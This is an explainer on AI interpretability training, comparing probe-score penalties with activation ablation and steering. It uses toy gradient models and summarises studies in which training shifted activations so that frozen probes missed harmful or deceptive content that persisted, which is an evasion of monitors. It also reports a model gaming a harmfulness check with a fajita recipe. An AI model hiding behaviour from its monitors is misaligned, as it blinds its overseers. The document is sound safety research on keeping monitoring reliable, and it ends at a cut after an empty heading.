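# Why editing activations exerts weaker evasion pressure than penalizing detector scores

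## Detectors, edits and the pressure to hide

A large language model processes text through a stack of layers to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. At each layer, the model computes an activation, a long vector of numbers, for each token. Researchers can often tell from these activations whether the model is writing something false or harmful.

Developers can also use this information in training, mainly in two ways. They can penalize the score of a detector that reads an unwanted concept from the activations, or they can edit the activations during training to remove or add the concept. Either method risks changing only what the detector reads while leaving the unwanted behaviour intact. The size of that risk depends on what the training signal rewards, which differs between the two methods.

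### Concept directions and probes

An activation with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. Many concepts seem to lie roughly along a single direction in that space, so that an activation further along the direction contains more of the concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found such a direction in a vision model. They placed each of 64 birds on a land background and on a water background, averaged the difference between the two activations, and scaled the result to length one. The resulting vector v is the concept direction for "water background". The dot product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how much of the concept an activation h contains, and is computed by multiplying h and v coordinate by coordinate and adding the products.

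A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. A linear probe computes a score s(h) = ⟨w, h⟩ + b, where researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on labelled examples so that the score is high when the concept is present. The direction w may differ from v if another direction separates the examples better, so an edit along v and a probe along w can involve slightly different features of the activations.

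Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is higher when the model does worse. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards from the output through the layers, so it also computes which direction each activation would have to move to lower the loss. A quantity that the loss does not depend on contributes nothing to the gradient.

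### Two uses of activations in training

A score penalty makes the loss depend on the probe:

total loss = task loss + λ · s(h)

with λ setting the strength. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, proposed two early versions, and named the obvious worry themselves: a monitor that becomes a training target may stop being reliable. A later variant appears in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from a group at ETH Zurich and Tübingen. There a token costs max(0, 1 + s), so a score of 0.5 costs 1.5, and the cost reaches zero only once the score has dropped to −1. The gradient runs from this cost through the probe into the weights that produced the activation. A penalty can also sit in the reward of reinforcement learning, where the model samples answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Goodfire,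 a company that builds interpretability tools, used probes as reward signals in this way against hallucinations, in Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*. In that arrangement the score decides which answers training favours, and no gradient need pass through the probe.

An edit changes the forward pass, the computation that leads from input to output. Ablation removes the component along the concept direction, and steering adds a fixed multiple of it:

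ablation: h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v

steering: h′ = h + αv

The later layers receive the edited activation h′ in place of the original h, and the loss measures the resulting output. Some developers use preventative steering, which steers the model toward an unwanted trait during training only, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait. Neither edit adds a probe's score to the loss.

### Hiding and removal

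Hiding means that the probe's score falls while the concept still drives behaviour, whereas removal means that the concept no longer drives it. The word "hiding" suggests intent, but none is required. The gradient routes signal around the constraint because doing so keeps reducing the loss. Fel and colleagues therefore prefer "circumvention" to the common term "obfuscation".

A network's behaviour doesn't determine which directions it uses internally. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* illustrates this with a construction that rotates everything the layers write into the activations and applies the reverse rotation wherever a layer reads from them. The outputs stay exactly the same, but a probe fitted before the rotation now measures the wrong direction. Hiding is therefore always possible in principle, and distinguishing it from removal takes several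 tests together.

The first check is a frozen probe, which is fitted before training and left unchanged. A drop in its score could equally mean that training removed what the probe detects or hid it. In the experiments of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against frozen probes moved the activations across the probe's boundary while harmful compliance stayed high. But a frozen probe can also fail when nobody has trained against it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model decayed to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Mapping between the old and new activations with a linear transformation plus a shift restored the probes in all nine cases, so the information had moved rather than been lost. This kind of change, which occurs whether or not training penalizes a detector, is called representation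 drift, and its size varies a great deal. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), reinforcement learning barely changed three concept directions, even when the model had learned to cheat on its coding tasks. Their cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence of evasion pressure unless there is a comparison run without the penalty.

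The second test is a fresh probe, fitted anew on the trained model. If it finds the concept where the frozen probe does not, the concept has been re-encoded along other directions. If the fresh probe fails too, removal becomes more likely, though how much more depends on the kind of probe. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring:

- the original probe, reused
- a new linear probe at the same layer
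- a new nonlinear probe at the same layer
- a probe at another layer
- a separate model that reads the input or output, which shows nothing about what remains readable inside the trained one

One of their bird experiments shows why the levels matter. During training, they applied LEACE, an erasure method that makes the average activation the same with and without the concept, at a middle layer. They then measured how well probes could tell the two backgrounds apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original probe scored 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, both near chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later. The averages no longer differed between backgrounds, but the way activations varied around them still did.

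A fresh probe that succeeds does not prove hiding either. A model may represent a concept without acting on it. For example, a résumé-screening model may encode an applicant's gender but ignore it when scoring. Some good behaviour requires representing the concept, since a model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it. So the third test is behaviour, measured without the probe. When the ETH group kept updating its probes during training, harmful compliance fell substantially, and a fresh probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as in the original model. By the definition above, that is not hiding, at least on the prompts they tried. Behavioural scores also have gaps. The trained models seldom refused. One of them, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas as a "bomb dish". That answer scores as harmless, but it leaves open what the model would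 do with a request that is harder to misread.

If the behaviour has survived but the frozen probe's score has dropped, the cause may lie in the text or in the activations. Running the same text through the old and new models separates the two. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, take answers in which the trained model cheats on a task, feed them to the model as it was before training, and apply the same probe to both sets of activations. If both scores are low, the model has learned to write answers the probe misjudged from the start, which they call semantic evasion. If the score is high in the old model and low in the new one, the representation has changed, which they call representation evasion. They call the difference between the two scores "representation drift". That difference alone cannot separate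 the effect of the penalty from drift in the narrower sense, which would have happened anyway. Separating those also requires the comparison run.

### The dispute over training on internals

The warning against training on interpretability tools predates most of the experiments. Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes two versions of it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". He argued for training only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the tools that analyse the method, because those tools are needed to detect misbehaviour. Byrnes agrees that straightforward training on interpretability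 is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but defends research on arrangements in which the reward does not directly change the part of the system that the interpreter reads.

The argument intensified in February 2026. On the 5th, Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, set out the company's programme of using interpretability to decide what a model learns from each piece of data in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The essay accepts the critics' points that naively backpropagating through a probe ruins the probe and leaves the behaviour in place, and that a crude edit can also fail. If the data require a concept and the developer deletes the concept's direction from the gradient, the model eventually learns another way to express it. McGrath proposed avoiding "fighting backprop" and possibly keeping separate interpretability tools for training and testing.

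In the discussion thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, a critic described Goodfire as a lab whose whole value proposition was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. Someone from Goodfire's side replied that they would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only with a strong solution for separating training from testing.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research on training with model internals, though not its immediate use in frontier models. He argued that all training optimizes some proxy for what developers want, and that whether internals are a worse proxy than behaviour is an unsettled empirical question. He also distinguished between putting a probe score in the loss, putting one in the reward, making edits such as steering and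 ablation, and doing any of these with regular refitting. He was more hopeful about cases where training has an acceptable alternative to breaking the intervention, and more worried about probes that developers keep refitting.

The best reply to Nanda, in the comments under his post, was that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and, behind that, its activations. A developer who trains on the activations and then sees nothing wrong may have only obfuscated them, and has nothing further upstream to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that nonlinear probes might keep working where linear ones fail. A literature review posted on the forum LessWrong in the summer of 2026 took roughly this position. It accepted several uses of internals in training, provided that developers validate the results with held-out detectors that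 do not fail together with the one they trained on. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because two probes may share blind spots that no one has measured.

Holding out a detector is sensible under either method, but it does not show how strongly the method pushes a model toward hiding. Developers have to look at the gradients to determine that.

### A model with two coordinates

A very small model is enough to follow them. Let the activation be (h1, h2), the output h1 + h2, and the target 2. The task loss is half the squared error:

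L = ½(h1 + h2 − 2)²

The unwanted concept lies on coordinate 1, and the probe reads that coordinate, so s = h1. The concept direction and the probe's direction are the same here, so we can ignore the difference between w and v. Coordinate 2 can carry either a harmless solution to the task or the same concept re-encoded, and the probe's score doesn't distinguish between them. For simplicity, training adjusts h1 and h2 directly, whereas in a real network it would adjust the weights that produce them.

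The task loss has the same gradient for both coordinates, h1 + h2 − 2. Training starts at (0, 0), where the output is 0, the loss is 2, and both gradients are −2, so both coordinates rise equally. With a step size of 0.25, the activation moves to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.75, 0.75), and approaches (1, 1), where the output is 2 and the loss is zero. Ordinary training thus ends with a probe score of 1 and half of the output coming from the unwanted concept.

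The point (1, 1) is only where this particular start leads. Every activation whose coordinates add up to 2 has zero loss:

| Activation | What coordinate 2 carries | Task loss | Frozen probe's score | Would a fresh probe find the concept? | Does the concept drive the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | nothing | 0 | 2 | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) | harmless solution | 0 | 1 | yes | in part |
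| (0, 2) | harmless solution | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| (0, 2) | the concept, re-encoded | 0 | 0 | yes, on coordinate 2 | yes |

The last two rows have the same activation, loss and score on the frozen probe, although one is removal and the other is hiding. Neither the task loss nor a penalty on h1 favors one over the other. In a real model, training would usually reach one more easily than the other, and much of what follows depends on this difference.

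Evasion pressure is any tendency of training to make a model hide behaviour from a detector. The pressure is direct when it comes from a gradient that passes through the detector. A score penalty with such a gradient exerts direct pressure, because lowering the score lowers the loss whether or not the behaviour changes. The claim tested here is only that editing activations lacks this direct pressure, because it leaves the detector out of the loss.

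An edit may still create some evasion pressure through indirect selection, in which training favours outputs, runs or settings that happen to score low, even with no gradient through the detector. Byrnes had written that his preferred arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the interpreter. On 13 February 2026 he added a correction, saying that if a deceptive plan that escapes the alarm turns up by chance, the reward will still make it more frequent.

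## What a penalty on a detector's score rewards

Differentiating the loss makes the direct pressure of a score penalty visible. With a linear probe, the penalized loss L_task(h) + λ · s(h) has this gradient on the activation:

gradient = ∇L_task(h) + λw

A training step of size η moves the activation against this gradient, so the penalty contributes a movement of −ηλw. That movement alone lowers the score by ηλ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The term λw is the same whether the concept is useful to the task, harmful to it or irrelevant. The task matters only through the other term, which may push the opposite way. Training settles where the two terms cancel. At that point, raising the score slightly would lower the task loss by λ times the increase. If the model can produce the same output in some other way, the task term stops opposing the penalty and the score keeps falling.

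Most penalties in use level off somewhere. The ETH group's penalty, max(0, 1 + s), has the gradient λw while the score is above −1 and no gradient below that. Wehner and Fritz penalize the probability p that a logistic probe assigns to toxicity, so their gradient is λp(1 − p)w. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the push weakens as the probe grows more confident that a text is toxic. Both gradients still point along w wherever they are nonzero. With a nonlinear probe, the gradient of its score replaces w and varies between activations.

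In a real network, backpropagation carries λw into the weights of the layers before the probe. The layers after it can't affect the score, so they receive only the task gradient. As the earlier layers move the signal away from w, the task gradient trains the later layers to read it in its new place. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda writes that such a loss gives "strong gradient signals on how to break" the probe.

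### Changing the detector's reading and nothing else

We can also use the rotation described earlier as a way to fool a probe to test a loss function. We replace every activation h with Rh, where R is a rotation, and every weight matrix M that takes the activation as input with MRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Since MRᵀRh = Mh, the outputs and the task loss stay the same, but the frozen probe's score becomes ⟨w, Rh⟩ + b.

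In the two-coordinate model, a quarter turn moves the activation from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The weights that read it turn too, from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), so the output stays at 2, but the probe's score drops from 2 to 0. With a penalty of 0.1 times the score, the total loss drops from 0.2 to 0. This loss therefore rewards a change that lowers the detector's score without changing the model's behaviour. A loss computed from outputs alone is the same before and after the rotation.

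A shift works in the same way. Training can add a constant vector c to every activation and cancel its effect by subtracting Mc wherever a matrix M multiplies the result. This changes every score by ⟨w, c⟩. With c = −kw, every score drops by k‖w‖², on both harmful and harmless text. In a real transformer, normalization steps between layers make exact compensation harder, but approximate compensation is enough to lower the loss.

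The test establishes that hiding is rewarded, but whether gradient descent finds a way to hide depends on how much of the network has to change. Rotating a whole activation space requires coordinated changes in many matrices. Shifting the activations requires much less, and the ETH group found a shift. In the frozen-probe runs of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the activations for harmful and benign answers moved together along −w within the first few training steps, until the harmful ones lay on the safe side of the boundary. The two sets stayed as separable as before, as measured by the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training, a fresh linear probe reached 0.88 on one model and 0.90 on the other, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. *Fine-tuning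 with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes the same shift, but its experiments are too similar to provide much independent confirmation.

### The path from (2, 0) to (0, 2)

The two-coordinate model reaches the same end by ordinary gradient descent, with no rotation supplied by hand and the output weights fixed at 1. Let it start at (2, 0), where the output is already correct and depends entirely on the unwanted concept. Add the penalty 0.1 · max(h1, 0), which stops pushing once the reading reaches zero:

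L = ½(h1 + h2 − 2)² + 0.1 · max(h1, 0)

While h1 is positive, the gradient is (h1 + h2 − 2) + 0.1 on coordinate 1 and h1 + h2 − 2 on coordinate 2. The task error is zero at the start, so the only gradient is the penalty's 0.1. With a step size of 0.25, h1 falls to 1.975 and the output falls slightly short of its target. The task gradient now pushes both coordinates up, but the penalty outweighs this push on coordinate 1, so h1 keeps falling while h2 rises.

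| Step | h1 (probe's reading) | h2 | Output | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 1.975 | 0 | 1.975 | 0.198 |
| 80 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 1.95 | 0.099 |
| 158 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.001 |
| end | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Within a few steps the output settles at 1.95, and each later step moves 0.0125 from the first coordinate to the second. When h1 reaches zero, the penalty stops and the output returns to its starting value. Training ends at (0, 2), where the probe reads zero.

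The size of the penalty affects how fast the transfer happens and how much accuracy is temporarily lost, but not where training ends. With λ = 0.01, the transfer takes about ten times as long. A short run with a weak penalty may therefore end before the transfer is complete, with a lower reading but the concept still mostly where it was. An experimenter could easily mistake this for a detector that resists training.

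### When honest removal is the cheaper route

The final point (0, 2) can still be either removal or hiding. Splitting the second coordinate into a harmless solution, x, and the concept in a new encoding, y, shows what decides between them. Let the output be h1 + 2x + y, with x and y starting at zero, and let e be the output minus the target. The task gradient is 2e on x and e on y, so one step changes x by −2ηe and y by −ηe. The change in x shifts the output by −4ηe, while the change in y shifts it by only −ηe. The harmless solution therefore supplies four-fifths of what replaces coordinate 1, or about 1.6 of the final output of 2, and the re-encoded concept supplies the other 0.4. Swapping the factors 2 and 1 would swap these shares.

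The penalty strength λ does not appear in this ratio. The penalty removes the signal from coordinate 1, and the task loss compensates through whichever route changes the output most for a given change in the weights. Honest removal is easier when a harmless solution is already partly in place, fits the training data as well as the unwanted one, and needs little adjustment to strengthen.

Removal is also easy when the output ignores h1, because no task gradient opposes the penalty and the model simply stops writing the concept there. It is harder when the task needs the concept and offers no substitute. Suppose training cannot change coordinate 2, which stays at zero. The loss is then ½(h1 − 2)² + 0.1h1 for positive h1, with its minimum at h1 = 1.9, so the penalty lowers the reading only from 2 to 1.9. Bringing the reading to zero would take λ = 2, and the output would then be zero as well.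 In a model this small, a task that needs the concept blocks the penalty, but a larger network usually has room to encode the concept elsewhere.

The LessWrong post *Toy model of activation obfuscation* describes a small network that was penalized for exposing information it needed. The network had 12 blocks and had to compute a function of 32 inputs and one further number, which stood in for deception. The first two blocks were too narrow to complete the computation, so the network had to carry the number past the second block. At that point, the author penalized the network when a linear probe could read the number. After training, a fresh linear probe there scored an AUC of only 0.62, even though the author had refitted the penalized probe every two steps. Probes a few blocks later could read the number again. The task loss shows that the network was still using the number after the second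 block. It was about 0.007, and a network that discarded the number at that point could not have got below about 0.02.

That result shows that a network can evade detection when it has no acceptable solution available. The author lists as an open question what would happen if the network had a harder but acceptable solution, which is the more realistic case. Penalizing probe scores at several layers at once produced networks that were worse at solving the task while avoiding detection, since each additional probe rules out some of the easy ways to avoid it.

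The ETH experiments are more worrying because training hid the harmful behaviour from the probes, even though removing it would have added almost nothing to the loss. Besides the probe penalty, the loss had only an anchor that kept the model's predictions on benign exchanges close to those of the original, so no term favoured harmful answers. Yet with frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero while the harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. A plausible reason is that one constant shift satisfies the penalty on all tokens at once, while changing how the model treats harmful requests involves many separate computations. Once every score had passed −1, the penalty also had no gradient left to change anything else.

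### Toxicity in a small language model

Wehner and Fritz compared a penalty whose gradient passes through a probe with a method that uses the probe only to choose training data. They used toxic comments from online discussions and a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, that had no alignment training. To fit the probes, they had the model reply to the comments, labeled the replies as toxic or not with a separate text classifier, and trained each probe on the activations from 500 replies.

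The supervised method fine-tuned the model on 10,000 comments with the loss

language-modelling loss + λ · p(h)

where p(h) is the toxicity probability from a frozen probe and λ was 1. The imagined use is training on an unfiltered scrape of social media without picking up its tone.

The preference method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. For each of 10,000 prompts the original model wrote five replies. The one with the lowest probe score became the "chosen" reply and the one with the highest became the "rejected" one. As a baseline, the text classifier ranked the replies instead. For a reply y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. The loss for a pair is

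−log σ(β · [r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model may drift. The probe's score appears nowhere in this formula. It has done its work before training begins, by deciding which reply is called "chosen".

Wehner and Fritz then measured the share of toxic replies to 100 held-out prompts and the AUC of three kinds of probe: those used in training, held-out probes fitted beforehand on other data, and fresh probes.

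| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, 1 probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, 10 probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

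The original model gave toxic replies at a rate of 0.22 or 0.23. Plain supervised training raised this to 0.38, and adding the penalty lowered it only to 0.35, a difference that comes from a single run and is well within the noise. A second set of runs varied λ from 1 to 1,000 with three ways of combining ten probes. Toxicity ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 with no steady decline as λ increased, compared with 0.40 without a penalty. If the model had been reducing the penalty by becoming less toxic, a thousandfold increase in λ should have made its replies less toxic. The flat gradient of p(h) near 0 and 1 may partly explain why it didn't.

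The detectors remained fairly accurate. With one probe in the loss, that probe's AUC fell from 0.974 to 0.942, but a newly trained probe reached 0.973, so toxicity was still linearly readable, along a slightly different direction. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* had guessed that backpropagating through a specific probe would mostly just stop that probe from working, and the results show a mild version of that effect.

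The AUC can understate the damage because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose toxic replies score 2 and harmless ones −2, and training lowers every score by 3, to −1 and −5. A monitor that raises an alarm above zero would catch nothing, but the AUC would still be perfect. Wehner and Fritz believe something like this happened. They think training lowered the scores but mostly kept their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. A developer who knows about the shift and has labelled examples from the new model can easily lower the threshold, but the monitor no longer works if the old threshold is kept.

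Geometry helps explain why the held-out probes kept working. Ten probes fitted on different samples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. If two probes have weight vectors of length one and a cosine of 0.25, moving an activation along the first vector until the first score falls by 1 lowers the second by only 0.25. The penalty constrains one number per activation and leaves every direction perpendicular to w free. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which uses a related penalty to make memorized text look like other text inside a model, states that the constraint covers the penalized direction and that a probe able to use another direction escapes it. A variant that removed directions one at a time, with a new probe fitted each time, needed four removals to bring the probe below 0.55.

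### Differentiating through a probe and ranking with it

The preference runs lowered toxicity much more than the penalty did. Later probes were more accurate after preference runs that used the probe as judge than after those that used the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference learning gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probe uses, because the model has to distinguish chosen replies from rejected ones.

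The rotation test doesn't support that explanation. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two replies, so rotating the activations and undoing the rotation in the weights doesn't change it. The loss therefore rewards neither moving the concept away from the probe's direction nor keeping it there. The text-classifier runs use the same formula with different labels, so the gap between fresh-probe AUCs of 0.770 and 0.926 has to come from the choice of pairs, the text the trained models wrote, or chance. Chance is plausible because both methods left few toxic replies to test on and the paper reports only one seed.

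The two methods still differ in that only one directly rewards hiding. When the loss contains the probe's score as a function of the activation, the gradient gives the exact direction that lowers the score. Training on texts ranked by the score provides no such direction, though the ranking can still favour texts that the probe misjudges and so select for hiding indirectly. *The Obfuscation Atlas* makes a similar argument about penalties placed in the reward of reinforcement learning.

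The two methods are easy to confuse because both are called "training against a probe" and both start from the same scores. Checking whether a rotation would change the loss distinguishes them without an experiment.

### An older case: removing demographic attributes

Fairness researchers met the same problem before deceptive language models became a concern. They wanted classifiers that ignored attributes such as race or gender, so they often trained a network until a second classifier, the adversary, could no longer guess the attribute from the network's internal representation. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether the representation still contained the attribute after this training.

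Their network turned a tweet into a vector and used the vector to predict, for example, whether the tweet was positive or negative. The adversary was trained to predict the author's race from the same vector, with dialect as a rough proxy. A gradient-reversal layer between the two left the forward pass unchanged and multiplied the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. Each training step therefore improved the adversary while changing the network to make the adversary's predictions worse.

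A score penalty pushes every activation along −w, whereas gradient reversal with a linear adversary pushes one group's activations along −w and the other's along +w, so the groups move toward each other. Shifting both groups across the adversary's boundary together gives no lasting advantage, because the adversary keeps training and adjusts its threshold.

The vectors still encoded race after adversarial training. The data were balanced, so guessing gave 50% accuracy. Without an adversary, a classifier trained afterwards on the finished vectors recovered race with 64.5% accuracy on the sentiment task. With adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which looked like complete success. But when Elazar and Goldberg trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, it reached 56.0%. On tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, it reached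 59.7%.

The same thing happened on a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The fresh classifier recovered race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%, while the adversaries were near 50% on all three. Without an adversary, the figures were 71.5%, 60.1% and 59.4%, so the training had removed a fair amount of the information on race and very little on gender or age.

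Making the adversary larger or weighting it more heavily reduced the leak on some tasks and increased it on others. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the sentiment result to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. A fresh classifier also recovered the attributes from the network's own training data, so overfitting was not the cause. The adversary's accuracy during training measured how well that adversary kept up with a network that changed at every step, which is weak evidence of what another classifier could find. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that researchers must check the result with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

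Later work has mostly confirmed the warning and looked for better methods. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), adversarial erasure is often incomplete and its training can be unstable. A family of linear methods, including LEACE, uses projections instead of an adversary. Some have proven guarantees, but only against linear probes. Nonlinear methods do better in tests but offer limited guarantees.

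Simai and colleagues propose an erasure method that trains an encoder to produce a vector statistically independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original activation from that vector and the attribute's value. If the reconstruction is perfect and the independence complete, the vector contains everything in the activation except the attribute. On a set of short biographies, classifiers trained on these vectors predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance in those data, and profession with about 74%. With the best earlier method, profession accuracy was about 61% at the same level of erasure. On the dialect data that Elazar and Goldberg had used, the new method matched or beat that earlier method, even when the earlier method had access to the task labels.

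These methods work on activations from a language model with fixed weights, so the model cannot re-encode what they remove. Their proof also covers only the ideal case. Real training on finite data only approximates both conditions, and Simai and colleagues still check the erased vectors by fitting new classifiers to them, including nonlinear ones.

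## What ablation does to the gradient

The erasure methods above work on activations from a finished model. If a developer ablates a direction while the model is still training, the weights can respond to the edit, and the gradient determines how. Let v be a vector of length one. Ablation replaces each activation h with

h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h

where I is the identity matrix and vvᵀ is the matrix that turns h into ⟨h, v⟩v. This is the earlier formula h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v in matrix form. Let g be the gradient of the loss on h′. The chain rule then gives the gradient on h, and multiplying by vᵀ gives its component along v:

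gradient on h = (I − vvᵀ)g

component along v = vᵀ(I − vvᵀ)g = vᵀg − (vᵀv)vᵀg = 0

The last step uses vᵀv = 1. The result holds for every loss and every input, however useful or harmful the concept is to the task. Even large changes along v leave the loss unchanged, because h and h + cv produce the same h′ for any number c. Changes to the weights before the edit therefore can't reduce the loss by raising or lowering the reading along v at that point. A score penalty, by contrast, adds λw to the gradient regardless of the task.

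Ablation also stops the next layer from learning to read the direction, because a weight's gradient is proportional to the input it multiplies, and the input along v is now zero. Fel and colleagues prove that in a two-layer linear network, the weights that write the removed direction and the weights that read it both stop changing along that direction once ablation begins. Everything perpendicular to v trains as usual, so if the task needs the concept, the model can still learn to represent it along another direction. The gradient that drives this comes from improving the outputs, not from the probe's score.

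### From (2, 0) with coordinate 1 ablated

In the two-coordinate model, v is (1, 0) and the later layers receive (0, h2), so the output is h2 alone. Starting from (2, 0), the edit drops the output from 2 to 0 and raises the loss from 0 to 2. The gradient is 0 on h1 and h2 − 2 on h2. With the usual step size of 0.25, training proceeds as follows:

| Step | h1 (probe's reading) | h2 | Output with the edit | Output without the edit |
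|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 2.875 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.89 |
| end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The score penalty moved the model from the same starting point to (0, 2), where the probe read zero. The model ends at (2, 2) under ablation, and the probe still fires.

The last column matters for deployment because a developer who ablates a concept the model already relies on can't simply switch the edit off afterwards. Training made h2 replace the contribution that the edit removed. When the developer lifts the edit, the old contribution is added to its replacement, so the output is 4 instead of 2. The loss is 2 again, as it was when the ablation began, but the output now overshoots.

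One solution is to keep the edit in place at deployment, so the output stays at 2 and coordinate 1 has no effect on it. Another is to resume ordinary training after lifting the edit. The error then pushes both coordinates down equally, to (1, 1), so half of the output depends on the concept again. The best option is to ablate before the model starts using the concept. From (0, 0), training under ablation leads to (0, 2), where the output is 2 with or without the edit.

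The probe's score also depends on whether it reads h, before the edit, or h′, after it. The score on h stays at 2, but h′ has no component along v from the first step, regardless of training. Fel and colleagues measured their erasure methods after the edit, so the original probe's near-chance score of 0.44 under LEACE in their bird experiment follows largely from the edit and is not evidence that training hid the background from that probe.

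### The direction the probe reads

The proof protects a probe completely only if the probe reads exactly the ablated direction v. Suppose the probe's weight vector w has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with v. Then w = 0.8v + 0.6u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can still change the part of the score that comes from u. If u is coordinate 2 in the example, the score rises from 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 to 1.6 + 0.6 · 2 = 2.8, though it could fall with another task. The loss does not reward either change for its effect on the score, so this exposure is much milder than a penalty, but a frozen probe can still become inaccurate under ablation. The probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted on different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, which would leave a component of length 0.97 exposed.

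A developer could avoid this by ablating the probe's own direction, but that may leave the concept in use. Fel and colleagues showed this in a small network that classified inputs with seven numerical features, one of them unwanted. They compared the weight vector of the best linear probe for the unwanted feature with the direction in which that feature moved the activation on average, and found a cosine of only 0.27 to 0.52. After they ablated the probe's direction, a new linear probe could still read the feature perfectly, and the network's accuracy stayed at 0.79.

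This happens because the network writes the feature along one direction, while the probe's weights partly serve to cancel out other features that would disturb its reading. When the cosine between the two directions is 0.27 to 0.52, removing the probe's direction leaves 85% to 96% of the length of the feature's contribution. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in steering experiments, where the direction that best separated the examples was the least effective to ablate of those tested. Removing the plane that contains both v and w would protect the probe and remove the concept's main direction, but it would also remove more of whatever else the model keeps in that plane.

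### Other layers

The guarantee applies at the layer where the edit acts. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) edited that sum for every token at the output of one layer, so no information could pass around the edit. If a developer edits only one layer's contribution before it joins the sum, the rest of the sum still carries the concept along v and receives gradient there.

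Layers before the edit have more freedom than in the two-coordinate model. An early layer may write the concept along v, and a layer in between may convert it to another direction before the edit. In that case, the early layer receives gradient for what it writes along v. Fel and colleagues show that in a residual network, only the final matrix of the last layer before the edit is exactly frozen along v. The weights that feed a probe at an earlier layer can still change along v.

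Layers after the edit read h′ but add their own outputs to it, and these can have a component along v, so the concept may reappear on the ablated direction a few layers later. Some compensation occurs even without training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found partial repair after ablating single attention heads in models of various sizes and families. These experiments removed the outputs of whole components rather than a single direction, so the amount of repair may differ. To keep the direction ablated in later layers, a developer would have to ablate it at every layer from the edit onwards.

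### Changes that nothing rewards

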